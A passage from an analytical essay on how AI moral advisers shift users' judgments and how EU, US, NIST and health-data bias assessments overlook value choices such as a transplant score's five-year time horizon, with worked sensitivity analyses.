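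In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the two models, exchanging two or three messages on each, and then gave their own verdicts. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

Half the dilemmas describe a harmful act that would do more good than harm, so rules and well-being point in different directions. In the other half, the harm outweighs the good, and both outlooks reject the act. This lets researchers calculate two separate scores for each person:

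- the utilitarian score *U* is the share of acts she rejects in the second half minus the share she rejects in the first half;
- the rule score *D* is the share she rejects in the first half, divided by 1 − *U*.

Someone who rejects 5 of the 10 beneficial acts and 9 of the other 10 has a *U* of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. She cares about results, but when they do not decide her answer, she usually refuses to do harm.

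The two groups had similar scores before the conversations. Afterwards, those who had talked to the rule-based model had higher rule scores, and those who had talked to the utilitarian model had higher utilitarian scores. The table gives the differences between the groups in standard deviations.

| | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule score | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score | 0.98 | 0.73 |

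These are large effects for a single session. Lyu and colleagues call the later decline slight, but the gap in rule scores shrank by about two fifths. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their last answers instead of adopting a new outlook.

The second experiment partly answers that worry. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that did not talk to a model, and it also asked about 11 new policies that the models had not discussed, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, mandatory vaccination and the death penalty. According to the researchers' statistical analysis, talking to the rule-based model raised people's rule scores, which made them less willing to vote for any of the 11. The utilitarian model had no such effect, perhaps because people who agree that results matter can still disagree about what a policy would achieve.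 The evidence about policies is weaker than the evidence about dilemmas because the researchers could randomly assign the conversations but not the rule scores, and other changes in how people think may have accompanied changes in those scores.

If the effect is real, the usual tests of political balance would miss it. The 11 policies do not all belong to one party, so a model that made users warier of all of them would look even-handed between left and right while still favouring existing laws.

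The experiments also cannot show whether people's judgment got better or worse. A utilitarian and a Kantian could accept every figure in the table and still disagree about this. The utilitarian would say that the utilitarian model had taught its users something and the rule-based model had misled them, and the Kantian might say the reverse.

### Distrust as a defence

The research that Lyu and colleagues review is mixed on whether people are too suspicious of machines to be influenced by their moral advice. People tend to distrust moral advice from a machine because it has no feelings and no human mind. But they also resist moral arguments from other people when they suspect a hidden motive, and many assume that a machine has none.

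Distrust may also fade with use. Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports on a study by Christian Terwiesch, Gideon Nave and Lennart Meincke of the Wharton School. Most people would rather not take ethical advice from a computer, but they feel more positive about it once they see how good it can be. A survey of people who have never tried such advice is therefore a poor guide to how they will treat it later. Their warmer view doesn't show that the advice deserves their trust, since people can admire advice because it is well written or they already agreed with it.

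Unlike participants in an experiment, other users do not have to read the advice. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, point out that someone may accept advice without thinking, accept it only when it suits what she already wanted, ignore it, or look for a second opinion. They are criticising the artificial moral advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, which would apply a user's own principles for her. They also doubt that most people have a fixed set of principles to supply, because what people value shifts with their experience and with how a question is put. They think some of this flexibility is useful. If they are right, an advisor that consistently applies the principles a user entered last year may still give her advice she has good reason to reject.

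### Advisers that ask instead of tell

Some philosophers think moral advisers should help people think rather than hand them conclusions. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) distinguish deference from inspiration. You defer to a friend when he tells you it is raining and you believe him. With inspiration, he points at the window and you look for yourself. They want moral advisers to work in this second way, and favour a "Socratic" design that questions users about their reasons.

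Landes and colleagues mainly argue that people who let a machine settle their moral problems might get worse at moral reasoning, just as people who always follow a navigation app get worse at finding their way. If they lost access to the machine, they would be no better at doing the right thing than before, and possibly worse. Landes and colleagues think losing this skill would be more serious than forgetting how to read a map, because being able to reason morally is valuable in itself. They also argue that when an adviser is unreliable, taking inspiration from it is safer than deferring to it, because deferring depends on the adviser being right. A scientist whose colleague jokes that she got her statistics wrong, for example, may check them and find a real mistake that the colleague didn't know about.

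This argument is plausible, but the experimental evidence is mixed. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* describes three encouraging experiments in which people classified tissue samples from fictitious patients with help from a biased AI system. Warning them that the system could be wrong made them less likely to pick up its bias. Such a warning works by making people check the advice against what they can see. It may help less when someone is deciding which of two patients should get a liver, because even a close reading of both files won't show her who ought to come first.

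The experiments by Lyu and colleagues are less encouraging. Their participants discussed each dilemma with the model, could raise objections, and reached their own verdicts afterwards, but they still moved towards the model's outlook. Defenders of the Socratic design can fairly reply that these models argued for a position, which a Socratic adviser would not do. Researchers could test that reply by giving two advisers the same outlook, letting one argue and the other only ask questions, and comparing their users a few weeks later.

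Independent judgment also has drawbacks for other people. When Virginia's judges departed from the score, they spared many young offenders, but some judges also treated white defendants more leniently than black ones. An adviser designed to encourage more independence might have increased both the leniency toward young offenders and the racial disparity. A hospital may prefer its staff to defer to a good rule if their own judgments vary with the patient's race or the time of night. A nurse with a full waiting room also has no time to work through an adviser's questions about each patient.

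An adviser that only asks questions still has to choose which ones to ask. Suppose a surgeon is deciding whether to give a liver to the younger patient, Y, or the sicker one, O. "How many years would each patient gain?" leads her towards Y, while "Who will die first without the liver?" leads her towards O. Both questions are reasonable and neither is an instruction, but a surgeon who hears only one may believe she reached her answer entirely by herself.

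## What official bias assessments ask, and which value choices they leave out

An assessor who checks an AI system for bias may reach a one-sided answer, because she tends to look where the rules require. Governments and standards bodies have written many such rules, some binding and some voluntary. The rules show which value choices she has to examine and which she could miss while still following them.

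### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists systems used to triage emergency patients, decide who is eligible for public healthcare, estimate for the police whether someone will reoffend, and help judges apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* includes software that drafts judgments as an example. A score that ranked patients for liver transplants would probably count as high-risk if a public authority in the EU ran it, though lawyers could argue about whether a fixed statistical formula is AI.

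None of the high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but any system meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Legislators postponed the duties partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard, on quality management.

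When the duties start, the European Commission's *Annex IV* will require developers to keep a file on each high-risk system. The file must cover "what the system is designed to optimise for", the main design choices and the reasons for them, how accurate the system is for particular groups, and how the developer measured possible discrimination. *Article 10* also requires developers to state their assumptions about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under these rules, the makers of the American hospital software that predicted cost would have had to record that they were using cost to stand for illness, and an official reading the file could have asked whether cost was a good measure of illness for black patients.

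The Act goes well beyond comparing error rates, but it lets a developer describe an objective without defending it. Someone must sign the test reports, but this duty doesn't extend to the choice of objective. The statisticians who developed the UK liver score, for example, could have written that they counted survival only up to five years because their data stopped there. That would have been true and would have satisfied the Act.

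The European Commission's *Article 9* also requires that any remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who makes that judgment. In practice it will usually be the developer, who runs the risk management. Developers must test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance, but these determine whether a system passes the test, and may be unrelated to the score at which it recommends action.

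Before public bodies first use most of the systems on the list, the European Commission's *Article 27* separately requires them to describe how they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, what harm it could do to those people, who will oversee it, and how people can complain. The complaints requirement would have helped Sarah Meredith, the young liver patient who had no way to appeal against her score. Public bodies must also state the "period of time" for which they will use the system, so a hospital could answer "three years from January" without disclosing that its score ignores everything after a patient's fifth year.

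The 2026 amendments made comparisons between groups easier. An auditor checking whether a system works equally well for different ethnic groups needs data that privacy law normally protects. A new article, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets developers of high-risk systems process such data when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Legislators extended the permission to organisations that use those systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They added no similar provision for comparing objectives, though this can often be done by running the same calculation a second time, without sensitive data.

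### The American health rule

American hospitals and insurers that take federal money already have to comply with a rule on decision tools, which is much shorter than the European one. Under eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), they must not use a tool to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must also make reasonable efforts to find the tools that use any of those traits as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

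The rule covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, "automated or non-automated", so it would apply to SOFA, the crisis triage score, even if a nurse added up the points on paper. Officials probably intended this, since the National Law Review traces the rule to their concern about bias in state plans for rationing care during the pandemic.

The duties to find and fix risky tools have applied since May 2025. In October 2025, a federal court struck out the wider regulation's provisions on gender identity, and a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the rest remains in force. It is less clear how strictly the regulation is enforced. The American College of Radiology pointed out in 2025 that the health department had reorganised and taken several compliance guides offline.

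The rule's main weakness is that the search starts from a tool's inputs. The software that predicted cost did not use race, so a hospital looking for tools that did would have missed it. The general ban on discrimination would still have covered the result, but only after someone noticed it. SOFA does not use race either, but it does use creatinine.

A hospital using a score like the UK liver score would at least have to examine it, because age is an input. The hospital might then reduce the influence of age, or argue that age is a medically sound predictor of survival. The section does not explain how to tell a sound use of age from a discriminatory one. The hospital also would not have to ask whether five years is the right limit, although the limit is one reason young patients rank so low.

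### Voluntary guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidance on AI bias in 2022. Reva Schwartz and her co-authors divided bias into three kinds: systemic bias, which comes from institutions and history; statistical and computational bias, from data and models; and human bias, from the people who build and use a system. They thought most efforts to fix bias dealt only with the data and the models.

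NIST used the same division in its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023, a voluntary list of things an organisation should do, some of which concern value choices. NIST asks organisations to check that what they measure represents what they care about, record the harm the system's errors could do, decide how much risk they will tolerate, and have senior leaders take responsibility for these decisions. This is fairly close to asking for the weights on false positives and false negatives. But each organisation sets its own tolerance, and the risk often falls on other people, such as defendants or patients, whom NIST recommends consulting.

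STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations on health data, which an international group of researchers, clinicians and patients published in 2024. People who create a data set should report who is missing from it, how they recorded traits such as ethnicity, and where the data may be biased. People who use it to build or test a system should work out which groups are at risk in their setting and compare the system's performance across them. This is good advice, and it might have exposed SOFA's problem with black patients much earlier. The recommendations don't cover thresholds, which is reasonable because they are about data.

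### Seven choices in four documents

The table compares these four documents on seven choices. The AI Act has two rows because it gives developers and public bodies different duties. "Required" means that somebody must state or examine the choice or, in the two voluntary documents, should do so. "Mentioned" means that the document refers to the choice but doesn't require or recommend that anyone state or examine it.

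| | Target variable | Time horizon | Weighting of outcomes | Threshold | Groups compared | Fairness measure | Who approved the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: developers | Required | Omitted | Mentioned | Mentioned | Required | Required | Omitted |
| AI Act: public bodies | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Omitted | Omitted |
| US health rule | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Mentioned | Omitted | Omitted |
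| NIST framework | Required | Omitted | Mentioned | Omitted | Mentioned | Required | Mentioned |
| STANDING Together | Mentioned | Omitted | Omitted | Omitted | Required | Mentioned | Omitted |

Some of these marks are debatable. For example, developers in the EU must describe their "main classification choices", which could be read to include the threshold. An assessor may also still examine choices marked "omitted". A careful developer would probably list a five-year limit among her main design choices, and a careful official would ask about it.

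Even so, all four documents deal with groups in some way, and none of them mentions the time horizon. This is most likely because most of these rules grew out of laws against discrimination, where the typical wrong is treating one group worse than another. A time horizon applies to everybody, so it doesn't look like discrimination even when it puts the young at a disadvantage. The general rules also have to cover job applications and credit scores, not just liver transplants, so their drafters could hardly list every choice that matters in medicine.

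The assessments cover the target variable more than the complaint that auditors look only at inputs would suggest, probably because of lessons from cases like the cost software. Developers must report a fairness measure, but they choose which one, so the requirement is weaker than it looks. Northpointe and ProPublica could both have met it while reaching opposite conclusions about COMPAS.

### How AI companies describe a fair adviser

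These rules fit a risk score better than a chatbot that gives moral advice, because a chatbot has no single target variable or threshold to record. The closest thing it has to a stated objective is the document in which its developer describes how it should behave.

Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people with deeply different moral and political views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its opinion, Claude may decline to give it while admitting that it has one. Anthropic wants this reticence mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is unclear. It does not want Claude to pretend that a settled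 question is open.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which since a major revision in 2025 has required models to assume "an objective point of view" by default and to have no agenda of their own. On a disputed subject, a model should describe the significant views fairly and give each attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how good its evidence is. OpenAI makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, which a model should plainly call wrong.

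The two policies would often lead to the same answer, and both companies have tested how well their models produce it, at least in politics. But Anthropic's comparison with a judge is closer to impartiality than to neutrality, because a judge keeps her politics to herself but still has to rule for somebody. OpenAI's formula is harder to apply to moral questions, because how widely a view is accepted may not match the evidence for it. In John Newton's youth, the slave trade was widely accepted. If a surgeon asks whether to give a liver to Y or O, there is plenty of evidence about survival but not much that bears directly on whether urgency matters more than years of life. The model would then have to allot attention mostly by popularity, and someone would have to decide whose views to count.

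Anthropic also lists values that Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm, including people's autonomy, fair treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups. It says the list is in no particular order and leaves the weighing to Claude's judgment. This is defensible, since fixed weights would go wrong in cases nobody had foreseen. But a surgeon cannot look the weights up, and an assessor would have to infer them from the model's answers, as Dickerson and colleagues did in their work on kidneys.

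### What a wider assessment could report

An assessor could show how a score's recommendation depends on the value choices. In an invented example, patient Y would live 3 years without the liver and 40 with it, and patient O would live half a year without it and 12 years with it. The last column shows how much a year gained by O would have to count, compared with a year gained by Y, for their claims to be equal.

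| Years counted | Y gains | O gains | Who gets the liver | Weight on O's years that gives a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4.5 | O | 0.44 |
| 10 | 7 | 9.5 | O | 0.74 |
| 14.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | Tie | 1.00 |
| 20 | 17 | 11.5 | Y | 1.48 |
| No limit | 37 | 11.5 | Y | 3.22 |

The switching point of 14.5 years is the 3 years Y would have lived anyway plus O's full gain of 11.5. The last column matters to a surgeon who thinks a year should count double when it goes to the sicker patient. She would choose O if the score covered 20 years, but Y if it covered whole lifetimes.

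A five-year limit is also an unusually abrupt way to give less weight to the distant future. Health economists normally discount instead, counting each later year for slightly less than the one before. NICE, which advises the NHS in England on which treatments are worth paying for, usually discounts by 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate Y gains about 19 discounted years and O about 9, so Y gets the liver. O would come first only if the rate exceeded about 12 per cent a year. A developer who wanted only to give distant years somewhat less weight would therefore not have chosen a five-year limit.

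The assessor should also vary the predictions. If O would live only 9 years with the liver, the recommendation changes at a limit of 11.5 years instead of 14.5. If Y would live 5 years without the liver, the recommendation changes at 16.5 years. With a five-year limit, O comes first in both cases. An auditor who tested only the predictions would therefore call the recommendation robust, which is true for these changes in the predictions but not for changes in the limit.

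For this pair, her report could be quite short:

- The score recommends O. It counts five years because the developers had no later data.
- It would recommend Y if it counted more than about 14 years, or somewhere between 11 and 17 years if the predictions are off by a few years.
- It gives a year of life the same weight whoever gains it.
- The name of the body that approved these choices, and the date.

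One pair proves little about a real waiting list, so she would also need to rerun the whole list under each limit and report how many patients would lose or gain an offer, and their ages.

Most of this is ordinary sensitivity analysis, in which analysts change an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes. Health economists use the term "threshold analysis" for finding the value at which a conclusion switches, such as 14.5 years. In 2016, Sara Steegen and colleagues proposed a broader method for psychology, the "multiverse analysis", in which researchers repeat a study under every reasonable combination of choices about the data. Net benefit curves already vary the weight on errors in a similar way, and Oregon's analysts ran a similar check when they replaced every survey value with 0.5.

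If nobody is sure how long Y would live, analysts can assign probabilities to the possible answers and average over them, and better data will narrow the range. They can't treat the time limit the same way, because averaging the results for 5, 10 and 20 years would produce another weighting of early and late years that nobody had argued for.

### The case against asking for more

Many people think assessments are already too long. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the recent amendments only bought time. EU legislators partly agree, writing in the amending law that compliance had proved a heavier burden than they expected. American officials also want to cut requirements. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* describes a December 2025 proposal to stop requiring developers of certified health software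 to provide "model cards", which give hospitals basic information about an AI tool. Officials estimated that the whole package of cuts would save $1.53 billion over the long term. Delay can also harm patients. Liver patients' groups were already complaining that agreed improvements to the UK scheme had taken more than five years.

The extra calculations take little work when a score already exists. For example, changing a formula's limit from 5 years to 20 is easy if someone has estimated survival that far ahead. It is harder to produce that estimate and to settle which alternatives to include. Regulators could limit the work by asking for these calculations only where a system rations something vital, like an organ or a hospital bed. The objection that this is too much work is stronger for chatbots, because an assessor would have to test a model on thousands of cases to learn what weights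 it applies, and start again when the developer replaced it.

Another problem is false precision. The figure "14.5 years" assumes that Y will live for 40 years, which no doctor can know, so an assessor should give a range, as the sample report does. But a single recommendation with no explanation is at least as misleading, because a surgeon who sees only O's name cannot tell that the recommendation depends on a time limit. A harder problem to prevent is developers picking alternatives that make their own choice look moderate. A developer who liked the five-year limit could compare it with limits of three and seven years and report that nothing changed. Someone other than the developer should therefore choose the alternatives.

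The most serious objection is that legislatures, not auditors, should decide objectives. An unelected auditor who declares that a hospital must count 20 years is making health policy under the name of a bias check. This is a good reason to stop her from failing a system because she dislikes its objective, but a weak reason to stop her from reporting what the objective does. Legislators choosing between urgency and years of life need to know how many patients the choice affects, and they are unlikely to work it out themselves. In practice, they often leave such details to others. The UK's five-year limit came from the statisticians' data, and the patient group that objected to it in 2015 had no vote to appeal to.

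Governments can also make politicians responsible for approving a system. Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments sort their systems into four levels by how much harm they could do, and a system at the highest level cannot operate without approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The ministers approve the system as a whole and may not look closely at its target or time limit, but voters can still hold them responsible for approving it.

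A defender of the present rules might answer that some choices are easier to live with when nobody spells them out. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt argued that societies often ration scarce goods in ways that hide the conflict between values, because open rationing would mean admitting that some lives come second. A committee that can agree on "transplant benefit" might never agree on whether to count 5 years or 20. But patients live with the result either way, and Sarah Meredith found out about hers by accident. EU developers will already have to write down what their systems optimise for. Regulators could also ask them to name whoever approved it, which would take almost no extra work, and patients would then know where to send their objections.
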